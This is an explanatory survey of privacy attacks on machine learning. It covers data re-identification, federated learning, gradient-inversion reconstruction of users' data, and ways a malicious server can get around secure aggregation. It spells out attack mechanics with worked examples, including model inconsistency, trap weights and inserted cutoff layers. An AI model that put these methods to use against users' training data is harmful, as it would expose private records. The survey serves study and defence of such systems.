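# How architectural safety claims hold up under adversarial testing: the record of privacy-preserving machine learning

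## What does it mean to call a system private because of how it is built?

Privacy-preserving machine learning studies how to train statistical models on personal data without exposing the people the data describe. Its methods include federated learning, in which phones or hospitals help train a shared model while keeping their own records, and synthetic data, which are artificial records that resemble real ones. Companies and public bodies have presented such methods as private by design, and for about a decade researchers have tried to break them. The results are also relevant to AI safety, where developers sometimes argue that a system is safe because of how it is built.

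People who call a system private can support the claim in three ways. An architectural claim is based on how the system's parts are arranged and how information flows between them. For example, a keyboard app might be called private because the typed text stays on the phone. In an adversarial evaluation, an attacker with stated knowledge and powers tries to defeat the protection. A hospital might hire a team to try to put names to the records in a dataset, and publish the dataset if the team fails. A formal guarantee is a proven bound on what any attacker within a stated model can achieve. Differential privacy, the main example in this field, limits how much one person's data can change the distribution of a system's outputs.

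An architectural claim can be true without implying privacy, because a system can keep data in place and still send out information about them. Failed attacks are evidence only about the attackers who tried, and a more skilled attacker may succeed. Even a proof of privacy applies only when its assumptions hold.

### Models, gradients and attackers

A model, in this setting, is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input into a prediction. A keyboard's model takes the words typed so far and predicts the next one. A training example pairs an input x with the right answer y, for instance "see you" with "tomorrow". The loss ℓ(x, y; w) measures how badly the model with weights w does on that example, and training looks for weights that make the average loss over all n examples small:

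f(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; w)

The gradient ∇f(w) is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving how fast the average loss rises as that weight increases. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly computes the gradient on a batch of examples and moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction: w ← w − η∇f(w), where η sets the step size. Computing the gradient requires the examples, so whoever receives a gradient receives something derived from them.

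How much that matters depends on who the recipient is. A threat model states who the attacker is, what they can see and what they can change. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) considers four kinds of attacker: people who control a participating device, people who control the server, engineers who see the models that training produces, and people who have a copy of the finished model. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but analyses everything it receives. A malicious server may depart from the protocol to extract data. The same system can protect people well against an engineer and not at all against a malicious server, so calling it "private" without giving a threat model is too vague to test.

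Attackers also have different goals. Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was in the training data, which is harmful in itself if the data come from, say, an addiction clinic. In attribute inference, the attacker already knows some facts about a person and works out another, such as a diagnosis. Reconstruction recovers training examples exactly or almost exactly.

### Anonymised records before machine learning

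An older attack, re-identification, puts a name to a record that has none. It defeated an older architectural claim that records without names are anonymous.

In the 1990s the Massachusetts Group Insurance Commission, which buys health insurance for state employees, held medical records on about 135,000 employees and their families. It believed the records were anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for twenty dollars. Both files contained ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney (2002) recounted in *k-Anonymity* that six people on the voter list shared the birth date of the governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in Weld's ZIP code, which was enough to link the governor to a set of diagnoses and prescriptions. Sweeney also estimated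 from the 1990 census that ZIP code, birth date and sex together probably singled out 87% of Americans.

The epidemiologist Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, disputed how much the case proves. The voter list held only about 55% of Cambridge's residents, so an unlisted man could have shared Weld's birthday and ZIP code. Barth-Jones put the chance that no other man of Weld's age in Cambridge shared both at 62%, and cited a later national estimate of 63%, compared with Sweeney's 87%. The match was secure because Weld had collapsed in front of an audience and newspapers had reported the hospital, the tests and the diagnosis. This is a good reason not to generalise from a governor to an ordinary resident, but the commission's claim still fails because an attacker can also read newspapers.

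Sweeney's remedy was k-anonymity. The data holder identifies the quasi-identifier, the set of attributes that someone could link to outside information, then coarsens or removes values until every combination of those attributes in the table appears at least k times. For example, a birth date becomes a birth year, and a ZIP code loses its last digit.

Anyone can check that a table has this property, but the property does not limit what an attacker learns. Sweeney's example, with k = 2, contains two Black women born in 1965 in ZIP codes beginning 0213, and both have hypertension. Someone who knows that a neighbour of that description is in the table cannot tell which row is hers but still learns her diagnosis. Sweeney stated openly that the method also assumes the data holder can recognise every attribute that might appear in outside data. She conceded that a holder cannot always know what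 each recipient knows, and looked to policies and contracts for protection in those cases.

In October 2006 the film-rental company Netflix published 100,480,507 film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. It told subscribers that they probably couldn't reliably find their own ratings in the data, even if they knew them all, because the release was a small sample and Netflix had altered it.

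Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested this with an attacker who knows a few films that the target has rated and roughly when. Their algorithm scores every record by how well it matches those facts, giving more weight to films that few people have rated. It accepts the best record only if its score exceeds the second-best by more than 1.5 standard deviations, and otherwise reports no match. With eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, and dates up to two weeks off, the attacker could uniquely identify 99% of records. For 68%, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough.

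Those figures come from simulated attackers, whose knowledge the researchers drew from the records themselves. To test the attack with real outside information, they took a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database, where people post ratings publicly, and matched two of them to records in the Netflix data. The matching records scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best candidates. Because the sample was small and they could not confirm the matches, the researchers presented the result as a proof of concept. It does not estimate how many subscribers were exposed in practice. The perturbation of the data was slight. Two acquaintances supplied their real rating histories, and at most 1 of 306 ratings differed for one and at most 5 of 229 for the other.

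k-anonymity would not have helped much here. Any film might be the one that a subscriber mentioned to a colleague, so there is no short list of linkable columns to coarsen. Most subscribers also had no close neighbour in the dataset, and grouping such records would have wrecked them for the contest.

The insurance commission and Netflix both made the mistake of assuming what an attacker already knows. Looking back in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) argued that attacks only improve with time, so database privacy should rest on provable guarantees rather than the absence of known attacks. They also wanted to shift the burden of proof to the data holder, who should have to show that nobody can link the data to individuals.

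### One round of federated learning

Federated learning starts from a different idea. Instead of editing the records before sharing them, it leaves them where they are and sends the training to them. Google researchers introduced the term in 2016, with phones in mind: McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to learn from photos and typed text without uploading either. Training proceeds in rounds, and Avent and colleagues broke a typical round into five steps:

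1. **Selection.** The server picks some devices, usually between 50 and 5,000, from those that are idle, plugged in and on free wi-fi.
2. **Broadcast.** Each chosen device downloads the current weights wₜ and a training program.
3. **Local computation.** Device k runs the program on its own nₖ examples. In the simplest version it computes gₖ, the gradient of its average loss.
4. **Aggregation.** The server averages what the devices send back, counting each device in proportion to its number of examples.
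5. **Model update.** The server changes the shared weights: wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η Σₖ (nₖ/n) gₖ.

The cycle repeats for perhaps 500 to 10,000 rounds, over one to ten days. If every device takes part, the weighted average in the last step equals the gradient on the pooled data, so the server can take the same step as if it had collected all the data. McMahan and colleagues mainly used a variant called federated averaging, in which each device takes several gradient steps before replying and the server averages the resulting weights. On a next-word prediction task, this cut the rounds needed to reach a given accuracy from 820 to 35. In either version, each device sends the server its update.

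### The original claim and its retellings

McMahan and colleagues were fairly careful in what they claimed about privacy. They presented federated learning as an application of data minimisation, the principle of collecting only what a task needs. An update serves one purpose, the server can discard it after use, and the averaging does not require the sender's identity. They wrote that the method still requires "some trust" in the server and that the strength of the privacy benefit depends on what the updates contain. They left stronger guarantees from differential privacy or cryptography to future work.

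They also argued from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, that no computation on data can add information about them, so an update never contains more information than the raw examples. This is correct, but the theorem still allows an update to contain everything in the dataset. They added that updates will generally contain much less, but offered no proof, and the size of the updates alone gives no reason to expect it. In their next-word experiment, each simulated phone held at most 5,000 words, while the model had 4,950,544 weights, so an update contained at least 990 numbers for each word on the phone.

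A footnote in the same paper gives the counterexample of a model that scores a text by adding up one weight for each word in it. Changing the weight of a word that is absent from the text has no effect on the loss, so that entry of the gradient is zero, and the non-zero entries reveal which words the user typed. McMahan and colleagues thought that the summed gradients of a large neural network would be harder to attack, but acknowledged that attacks were still possible. Gradient inversion, the reconstruction of training data from an update, later confirmed that they were.

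The public version left out most of these qualifications. In *Federated Learning*, the post announcing the method on Google's research blog, McMahan and Ramage (2017) wrote that the method delivers its benefits "all while ensuring privacy". Further down, they explained that Google was still working on a production version of secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the participants' updates. Until that was in place, users had to rely on Google's promise to average updates immediately and store none of them individually, which the system's design did not enforce. The same month, a blogger gave the architecture as the reason for privacy in *Paper summary* (2017), telling smartphone users that "your privacy is preserved since your data remains on your device".

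Specialists soon restored the caveat. Avent and colleagues, with McMahan as one of two coordinators, wrote that baseline federated learning comes with "no formal guarantee of privacy". In CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), British officials working with the US standards institute NIST wrote that the method seems a perfect fit for privacy "at first glance", then described attacks that extract training data from updates and from finished models. In a 2025 report, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) and Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) credited federated learning with real benefits but warned against assuming that the exchanged data or the resulting models are anonymous. The software vendor Sherpa.ai publicised that report under the headline *EDPS Highlights Federated Learning as a Privacy Game-Changer*, although its own summary listed leakage through model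 updates among the challenges.

### Minimisation without anonymity

Much of this confusion comes from treating two properties as one. Data minimisation concerns who has access to data during a computation, how much they see and how long they keep it. Federated learning does provide this, because the raw records stay with their owners. A thief cannot steal them all from one central store, and the operator cannot easily reuse them for another purpose.

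Anonymity concerns whether anyone can link a system's output to a person, and minimisation does not provide it. For example, an app could search a phone's messages for the name of one disease and send its maker, under the owner's account, a single bit recording whether the name was found. The app could hardly collect less data, but its maker still learns what the owner would want to hide.

CDEI distinguished two kinds of privacy in a federated system. Input privacy means keeping individual updates from whoever aggregates them, and output privacy means limiting what the finished model reveals. Neither guarantees the other. Even if the server never sees an individual update, a model that has memorised part of its training data can expose that data to anyone who obtains a copy. EDPS and AEPD thought that reconstructing the original data from gradients and weights would be difficult or impossible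 in most cases, but they still told organisations to assess case by case, at the outset, whether anyone could extract information about an individual from what the participants exchange.

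## What can a server learn from the updates it receives in federated learning?

An update can contain the data that produced it. The simplest case is a model made of a single linear neuron, which multiplies each number in the input x by a weight, adds a constant b called the bias, and outputs z = w·x + b. Let δ be the slope of the loss with respect to z, that is, how fast the loss rises as the output rises. The chain rule then gives both parts of the gradient:

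∂ℓ/∂w = δx  and  ∂ℓ/∂b = δ

An honest-but-curious server that receives both parts can divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient and obtain x exactly.

Suppose a phone holds one example, x = (2, −1), and δ = 0.5. The phone sends the weight gradient (1, −0.5) and the bias gradient 0.5, and the server divides the first by the second to recover x = (2, −1). The server can do this without the right answer y or any information about the phone's owner. The division also works if the phone takes one training step and sends the changes in its weights and bias instead, because the step size multiplies both and cancels.

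Batching makes this harder. Add a second example, x′ = (0, 3) with δ′ = 0.25, which contributes a weight gradient of (0, 0.75) and a bias gradient of 0.25. The phone averages over the two examples and sends (0.5, 0.125) and 0.375. The ratio is now (4/3, 1/3), which matches neither example. It is a blend of two-thirds x and one-third x′, and many other pairs of examples would give the same blend. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, give the general rule for a batch of B examples:

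ratio = Σⱼ αⱼxⱼ, where αⱼ = δⱼ / Σₖ δₖ

A wide layer can undo some of this mixing. Many networks pass z through a function called ReLU, which outputs zero whenever z is negative, and an example that leaves a neuron at zero adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If another neuron in the same layer responds to x′ but not to x, its ratio is exactly (0, 3). A layer with thousands of neurons gives the server thousands of ratios, and some may come from a single example. These can be hard to identify because a blend of two patients' data can look just like one patient's data.

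Some attacks use linear algebra to recover the individual examples in a batch. The weight gradient of each neuron in a layer is a linear combination of the inputs in the batch, so together the gradients confine those inputs to a small subspace. Diana and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 in which an honest-but-curious server used this structure to recover batches of up to 200 examples. The method works only when the batch size is smaller than the number of values in each input, which is usual for images and text but rare for tables with a few dozen columns.

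### Searching for an input that fits

Division works on a fully connected layer that receives the raw input, and most image networks do not begin with one. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu and colleagues replaced the division with a search. The server knows the model's weights, because it sent them out. It starts from random noise, computes the gradient that this guess would have produced, and adjusts the guess to bring that gradient closer to the one it received:

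minimise over x and y:  d(∇ℓ(x, y; w), ∇ℓ(x\*, y\*; w))

Here x\* and y\* are the phone's real example and d is a measure of distance. The procedure resembles ordinary training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) point out in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* that Zhu's public code attacked fairly simple networks such as LeNet, with smooth activation functions and few layers.

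Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, extended the attack to higher-resolution images and to ResNets, a much deeper family of networks. They compared only the directions of the two gradients and ignored their lengths, and they added a penalty, called total variation, on differences between neighbouring pixels. With g(x) for the gradient of the guess and g\* for the one received, the objective became:

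minimise over x:  1 − ⟨g(x), g\*⟩ / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g\*‖) + λ·TV(x)

The first part of the objective is zero when the guess's gradient points the same way as the gradient the server received. The penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels steers the search towards natural-looking images, since those differences are large in random noise. The attack uses only the sign of each slope when adjusting the guess. The label y no longer appears in the objective because an attacker can often read it from the gradient before the search begins.

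According to Valadi and colleagues, this objective has hardly changed since, and later attacks have improved mainly by assuming that the server has more information. Some of it can come from batch normalisation, a common component that rescales a network's internal values using their mean and variance over the current batch. Phones may send running averages of these statistics along with the gradient. At the usual setting, the new running mean is nine-tenths of the old one, which the server sent, plus one-tenth of the mean of the phone's batch. If the server sent 1.0 and received 1.2, the batch mean was 10 × 1.2 − 9 × 1.0 = 3. The server can then require its guess to reproduce that value, which improved the reconstructions in Valadi and colleagues' tests.

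### Words typed on Gboard

A server can recover text without any search. In 2022 Suliman and Leith attacked the model that predicts the next word in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, and reported that an honest-but-curious server could use individual updates to reconstruct what users had typed. *Re-evaluating the Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning*, a follow-up by Suliman, Leith and Halimi, explains the mechanism. Gboard's model ended in a layer with one output and one bias for each of 9,502 dictionary words, and it turned the outputs into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a word's output is that word's probability p, except for the word the user typed next, where it is p − 1. Only the typed word therefore has a negative slope.

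Suppose a model's dictionary has three words, "home", "late" and "pregnant", and the model gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the user types "pregnant", the bias gradients are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.9, and the server can identify the word because its gradient is the negative one. Over a longer text, the server receives the sum of each word's gradients. A word the user never typed has only positive gradients, so a negative sum proves that the user typed the word at least once. The server may miss a common word that the user did type, because the sum can be positive if the model repeatedly gave that word a high probability.

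The same reasoning holds when the phone takes many training steps before sending its update, provided it uses plain gradient descent, because every step adds a positive term for every absent word. Averaging over many phones does not change the signs, although the server then learns only that somebody in the group typed the word. Suliman and colleagues simulated phones that each trained on 64 sentences from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and attacked the resulting change in the shared model. Combining more phones gave little protection until they removed the final layer's bias, after which the attack weakened as the number of phones grew.

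This recovers a set of words without their order, but an attacker can then use the language model to find likely orders and assemble sentences. The last layer of Gboard's network thus revealed the same information as the simple model in McMahan and colleagues' footnote.

Suliman and colleagues also intercepted the traffic between a Pixel 4a phone and Google. The messages that accompanied federated learning contained device identifiers, and a related configuration request was tied to the user's Google account. Averaging updates doesn't require knowing who sent them, as McMahan and colleagues had argued, but the surrounding software sent enough information to identify the sender. Suliman and colleagues concluded that federated learning adds little privacy compared with uploading the raw text to a server that keeps it only in memory and deletes it after use, because users have to trust the operator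 in both cases. The comparison seems fair for Gboard as it worked then, before Google redesigned it, but is less convincing for models whose updates reveal less than the words themselves.

### The evidence that image attacks rarely work

Most research on gradient inversion concerns images, where there is a fairly strong case that the threat is not serious. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a systematisation of the field presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, called the attacks "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". They objected that published attacks usually assume that a phone puts all its data into one batch, takes one training step and sends the raw gradient. They then dropped these assumptions one at a time, but studied only image models and an honest-but-curious server.

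The server's reconstructions get worse quickly as participants take more local steps. After several steps, the server holds a sum of gradients, each computed at slightly different weights, and has to treat it as a single gradient. Du and colleagues scored the reconstructions with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, and counted anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. For batches of eight small images from CIFAR-100, a standard test set, a version of Geiping's attack scored 0.005 after one local step, 0.117 after four and 0.227 after eight. Phones or hospitals with thousands of examples would take far more steps. In the simplest version of federated learning, however, participants send a single gradient each round, so they don't get this protection.

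Larger inputs also help the defender. The attacks worked well on images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30, and poorly beyond those sizes. Du and colleagues supported this with a theorem that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has weights, at least one different batch produces the same gradient. The theorem does not apply even to a batch of 64 colour images at 128 by 128 pixels, which contains about 3.1 million numbers, because ResNet-18, the network in these tests, has about 11 million weights. Du and colleagues expected attacks to fail well before the theoretical limit, and the experiments support this.

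Even the better reconstructions often missed important details. In pictures of clocks, the attacks recovered the outline but not the time, and in other pictures they lost the numbers and lettering. Similarity scores can therefore overstate an attack's success, because a picture can score well even when nothing private in it is legible.

Du and colleagues attacked nine networks throughout 100 rounds of training and found them most vulnerable in the early rounds. For one of them, VGG-11, reconstructions were useless after about 15 rounds. I don't think this is much of a defence, since a server that keeps every update can attack the early ones.

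Lightweight processing of the updates worked better. In a simulation with 100 participants, rounding the numbers in each gradient to two bits protected the images and reduced accuracy by at most 5% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Clipping, which limits the size of the gradient, had almost no effect on the attacks. But Du and colleagues' overall conclusion that defence is easy depends on a generous standard, because they treated accuracy losses of up to 30% as acceptable.

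Hatamizadeh and colleagues studied medical images in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022). They found earlier attacks impractical when participants update their batch-normalisation statistics during training, as they normally would, but built an attack that worked in that setting. Valadi and colleagues note that this attack relied heavily on knowledge of how medical scans are structured, which does not carry over to ordinary photographs. However, a server that coordinates hospitals would have that knowledge.

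Valadi and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against image reconstruction, because they gave the attacker almost every advantage. Their server received the gradient of a single image after a single training step, along with the image's label, and they chose images that were vulnerable to attack. They tested five modern image classifiers at the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels. The attack recovered a partly recognisable picture from only one, Swin-T, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that picture almost entirely to noise. Three object detectors, which locate things in a picture and had not been tested this way before, resisted the attack in their normal training mode.

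Small design choices sometimes determined whether an attack succeeded. Valadi and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-18 with the same depth and width. The attack recovered meaningful content when normalisation came before each convolution (the operation that scans an image for local patterns), but failed when normalisation came after. Designers chose such details for accuracy, so any privacy they bring is a side effect that a later redesign could remove.

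Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one target image per setting and excluded attackers who use a generative model trained on similar data. They also warn that common medical-imaging systems, with small networks and low resolution, resemble the configurations they found vulnerable. Five of the seven researchers work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated-learning software. This makes replication by others more valuable, though it is no reason to dismiss the experiments.

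### Why attacks fail

An attempt to reconstruct training data from an update can fail because the update lacks the information or because the attack's search did not find it. Only missing information protects the data against a better attacker, and the same research includes cases where the information was present but the search failed.

When Du and colleagues attacked GoogleNet using its full gradient, the reconstructed image scored 0.205, well into the unrecognisable range. The score improved to 0.088 when they used only the gradient of one block, which holds 2.27% of the network's parameters. The full gradient includes that block's gradient, so the first attack failed even though the update contained the image. Valadi and colleagues met a similar problem with YOLOv8-nano, one of the object detectors, in an unusual mode where normalisation uses fixed statistics. The mismatch between gradients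 varied by only about one part in ten billion along the path to the correct image. The attack produced a uniform image in ordinary single-precision arithmetic but recovered faint but visible structure when run in double precision.

To separate the two kinds of failure, Valadi and colleagues designed a probe that uses the true image and provides much better evidence than a blurry output. It moves in small steps along a straight line from random noise to that image. At each step, it checks whether moving towards the image reduces the mismatch more than any of ten random moves of the same length. For the three detectors in normal training mode, a random move reduced the mismatch more in 88% to 97% of the comparisons, so a search that starts from noise gets almost no guidance towards the image.

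It is still not proof, because a better search does not have to follow that line. The probe also gave the opposite reading for two classifiers, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, which resisted the attack even though moving towards the image nearly always won. At 224 by 224 pixels the probe did not distinguish vulnerable models from resistant ones, so it does not support the failures on full-size images.

A survey of failed attacks can also go out of date. Du and colleagues wrote that attacks that solve equations could recover only a single image from a shallow network unless the attacker tampered with the model. Diana and colleagues describe attacks that go well beyond this limit, on batches of up to 200.

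The negative results also do not transfer easily to language models. Du and colleagues considered the threat to these models limited for now, because most attacks on text had targeted models that classify a passage, while federated language models mostly learn to generate text, which adds up gradients word by word. They also noted that large models use huge batches and that participants often train and send only a small part of the weights. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could reconstruct a large model's full training text. But Gboard's model was a federated text generator, and the word-by-word sum of its gradients revealed the typed words.

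Tables of records have seemed safer than images partly because attackers could not tell whether they had succeeded. A person can recognize a reconstructed face, but a wrong row in an income table looks as plausible as a right one. Diana and colleagues developed an attack that checks its own results. It sets the weights and biases of several neurons so that their activation boundaries divide the space of possible records into slices. It then applies an algebraic test for whether a slice contains exactly one record, and solves for that record only if it does. In their experiments, the attack recovered exact records from large batches.

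The attack undermines the idea that tabular data are naturally hard to reconstruct. It does not contradict the findings about honest-but-curious servers, because it requires a malicious server that chooses the model's parameters for the attack. An earlier attack by Vero and colleagues (2023) needs only an honest-but-curious server. It repeats the search ten to thirty times, uses agreement among the results to estimate their reliability, and keeps the values on which they agree. Diana and colleagues describe the output of this earlier attack as noisy and incomplete.

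Most of these experiments tested whether the server could reconstruct an example, but a server can learn sensitive information without doing so. Du and colleagues note that attacks can infer which labels occur in a batch and how often, and that a label may itself be private, as when it records a purchase. Valadi and colleagues say their results do not show that gradients are free of private information. For a well-designed image model with large batches and many local steps, I think the evidence supports treating full reconstruction by an honest-but-curious server as unlikely, but it does not support calling the updates anonymous.

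### Two Swedish hospitals

Organisations have to make decisions while this dispute continues. In 2022 two Swedish healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, wanted to use federated learning to train a model that predicts which heart-failure patients will return to hospital within 30 days. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, supported the project. The Swedish privacy authority, IMY, chose it for its first regulatory sandbox, where it gives legal guidance on a new technology.

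The two healthcare providers had chosen federated learning to avoid disclosing patient data to each other. IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023) concluded that they could be disclosing it anyway, because the local weights might "remember" personal data. IMY's *English Summary* calls extraction by the other provider "possible, albeit cumbersome". The providers themselves estimated that an attack would take specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work.

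IMY based its finding on two attacks that start from the finished shared model, although Valadi and colleagues present the case as one about gradient inversion. In the first attack, membership inference, the attacking hospital would feed the model its own patients' records along with invented ones, and use the answers to train a second model that recognises records from the training data. It would then test other plausible records and discard any matches to its own patients. Since everyone in the training data had heart failure, each remaining match would suggest that a patient at the other hospital had the condition.

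The other attack was model inversion. The attacker varies a made-up record until the model predicts readmission with near certainty, then infers that such a record was probably in the training data. As described, the prediction is weak evidence for that, because a good model should also give a high risk to very ill patients who were not in its training data.

Gradient inversion was still a possible concern. With only two participants, each can work out the other's weights from the combined weights and its own, so each would know nearly as much as the server. For example, if one hospital's value for a weight is 0.2 and the equally weighted average is 0.5, the other hospital's value must be 0.8.

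IMY reached its conclusion by analysing the technique, and the project used no real patient data. The authority limited its finding to this configuration and did not prohibit the project. Patient data are generally secret and disclosing them requires a legal basis, but IMY did not assess whether an exception applied. It suggested technical measures such as simpler models, less overtraining and differential privacy. According to Valadi and colleagues, the project was not extended as a result of the review, despite its potential to improve care. They use the case to argue that exaggerated fears do harm. That argument is reasonable, but their own experiments were on images, so the hospitals cannot judge from them how risky a model trained on patient records would have been.

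They also report that Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to privacy-enhancing technology, but the document they cite comes from a government inquiry, not from IMY. The authority's own later remarks are more general. In April 2026, IMY (2026) said it was good to use privacy-enhancing technologies while presenting work on trusted execution environments (processor hardware meant to keep data secret from the machine's operator).

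*En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (2026), the report of Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen, supports greater use of privacy-enhancing technologies by public bodies. It says that federated learning protects privacy better than central training. But it also says, citing IMY's 2023 report on the risk of sharing models, that one can hardly rule out that a model retains personal data, and that federated learning therefore also needs other protections.

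## Does secure aggregation protect users from a server that cheats?

Most of the attacks above need a single user's update, and secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of all users' updates. Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published the best-known version in 2017. Every pair of users agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One user adds the mask to their update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the masked updates.

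Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo hold the values 3, 5 and 7. Ana and Ben share the mask 10, Ana and Cleo share 4, and Ben and Cleo share 6. In each pair, the person whose name comes first in the alphabet adds the mask:

- Ana sends 3 + 10 + 4 = 17.
- Ben sends 5 − 10 + 6 = 1.
- Cleo sends 7 − 4 − 6 = −3.

The server adds the three messages, 17, 1 and −3, and gets 15, the true total. With different masks, the values 1, 2 and 12 would have produced the same messages, so the server cannot tell what value each user holds.

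A real update contains millions of numbers and needs a mask for each. Two users therefore share one short secret s and feed it to a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches it into as many masks as they need. If vᵢ is the update of user i, that user sends:

yᵢ = vᵢ + Σ_{j>i} G(sᵢⱼ) − Σ_{j<i} G(sⱼᵢ)

Phones often lose their connection, and a missing phone leaves behind masks that don't cancel. The full protocol can repair the sum if enough users remain, but below that threshold the server gets nothing.

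Bonawitz and colleagues proved that the server learns nothing about the individual inputs beyond what follows from their sum. The proof compares the protocol with an imaginary trusted party who collects the inputs and announces only the total. It covers a server that departs from the protocol, even one that colludes with just under a third of the users. For such a server, the proof also assumes a trustworthy directory of users' cryptographic keys, since otherwise the server could invent users. The theorem does not cover how users arrive at the inputs being summed.

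### A server that chooses the inputs

In federated learning, each user computes their input to secure aggregation from a model that the server sent. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that a malicious server can exploit this to get around the protocol through model inconsistency, which means sending different models to different users in the same round.

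Suppose the server wants Cleo's update. It sends Cleo the normal model. Ana and Ben get a model with its weights set to zero and its biases to zero or below, so that every ReLU neuron outputs zero whatever the input. A neuron stuck at zero has a zero gradient, so Ana and Ben now contribute 0 instead of 3 and 5:

- Ana sends 0 + 10 + 4 = 14.
- Ben sends 0 − 10 + 6 = −4.
- Cleo sends 7 − 4 − 6 = −3.

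The masks cancel as before and the server learns only the sum, but the sum is now 7, which is Cleo's update. Adding more users does not help Cleo, because their updates would also be zero. If users take several training steps and send back weights instead of gradients, Ana and Ben return the weights they received, and the server subtracts those from the total. The trick cannot zero out the update to the final layer's bias, but that is a tiny part of the whole update, and Pasquini and colleagues could reconstruct images without it.

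The attack would work just as well if the imaginary trusted party in the proof computed the sum, so better cryptography inside the aggregation step cannot stop it. The theorem is correct and the attack does not break the protocol. The fault lies in how designers combined the protocol with federated learning. A sum protects a user's contribution only if the server does not know the other contributions, and in federated learning the server can choose them.

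Once the server has isolated Cleo's update, it is in the same position as it would be without secure aggregation. It still has to recover Cleo's data from the update, and the evidence on gradient matching suggests that this can be difficult for images. However, a malicious server can also tamper with the model it sends to Cleo so that the update reveals more.

Pasquini and colleagues built a subtler attack that tests whether one particular image is in the target's batch, without reconstructing any data. The server trains the target's model so that two chosen parameters receive a non-zero gradient only when that image, or one very like it, is present. It sends everyone else a model in which only those two parameters' gradients are zero, so the rest of their updates look normal. On a 20-layer ResNet and three image datasets, the attack detected the image every time it was present, and its overall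 accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128. The errors were false alarms, mostly caused by similar images.

### Recovering examples from the sum

A malicious server can also tamper with the model so that individual examples can still be recovered after averaging. These attacks use the division described earlier, which recovers an example exactly if no other example activates the same neuron. In a network that hasn't been tampered with, this happens by chance.

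*When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) used "trap weights" to make it more likely that only one input activates a given neuron. The server makes half of the neuron's weights positive and half negative, but draws the negative ones from a larger range, so most inputs leave the neuron at zero.

*Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) describes a more systematic method. The server inserts a layer in which every neuron measures the same thing, such as an image's average brightness, but each responds only above its own cutoff. If the cutoffs are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and three images have brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the first neuron's gradient mixes all three images and the second's mixes only the two brighter ones. Subtracting the second gradient from the first leaves only the darkest image's contribution, from which division recovers the image.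 To place the cutoffs, the server needs a rough idea of how brightness varies among users' images, which it can estimate from a small set of other images.

With 128 such neurons in front of a ResNet-18, the attack recovered most of a batch of 64 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, almost perfectly. In a direct comparison, Fowl and colleagues found it a much greater threat to privacy than trap weights. For much larger sums, the server can settle for one image. It sets two cutoffs so close together that, on average, one of the n images in the sum falls between them. The probability that exactly one does is:

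n × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹

This stays above 36% however large n becomes, so adding more people to the sum does not defeat the attack. Fowl and colleagues recovered an exact copy of one photograph from an update averaged over 16,384 images. The photograph showed a minibus, whose licence plate they blanked out before publication. The extra layer added about 1% to the model's parameters.

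After this attack, secure aggregation still hides who owned the photograph, unless the picture identifies them. Zhao, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed that protection in *LOKI*. Their server gives each user different convolution filters, which direct that user's images into a separate part of the next layer's gradient. These parts don't overlap when the protocol adds the updates, so the server can read each one separately and knows whose it is. In a simulation with 100 users who each trained for several steps on 64 images from CIFAR-100, the server recovered 5,290 of the 6,400 images in one round. Across three image datasets, the attack recovered 76% to 86% of the images, while earlier methods recovered less than 1% under the same conditions.

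### Fake participants

Random noise can protect users' updates, but if every user adds enough to hide their own data, the model becomes much less accurate. With distributed noise, each user adds only a small share, and together the shares give the sum the amount of noise that differential privacy requires. Secure aggregation is supposed to ensure that the server never sees an update with only one share of noise.

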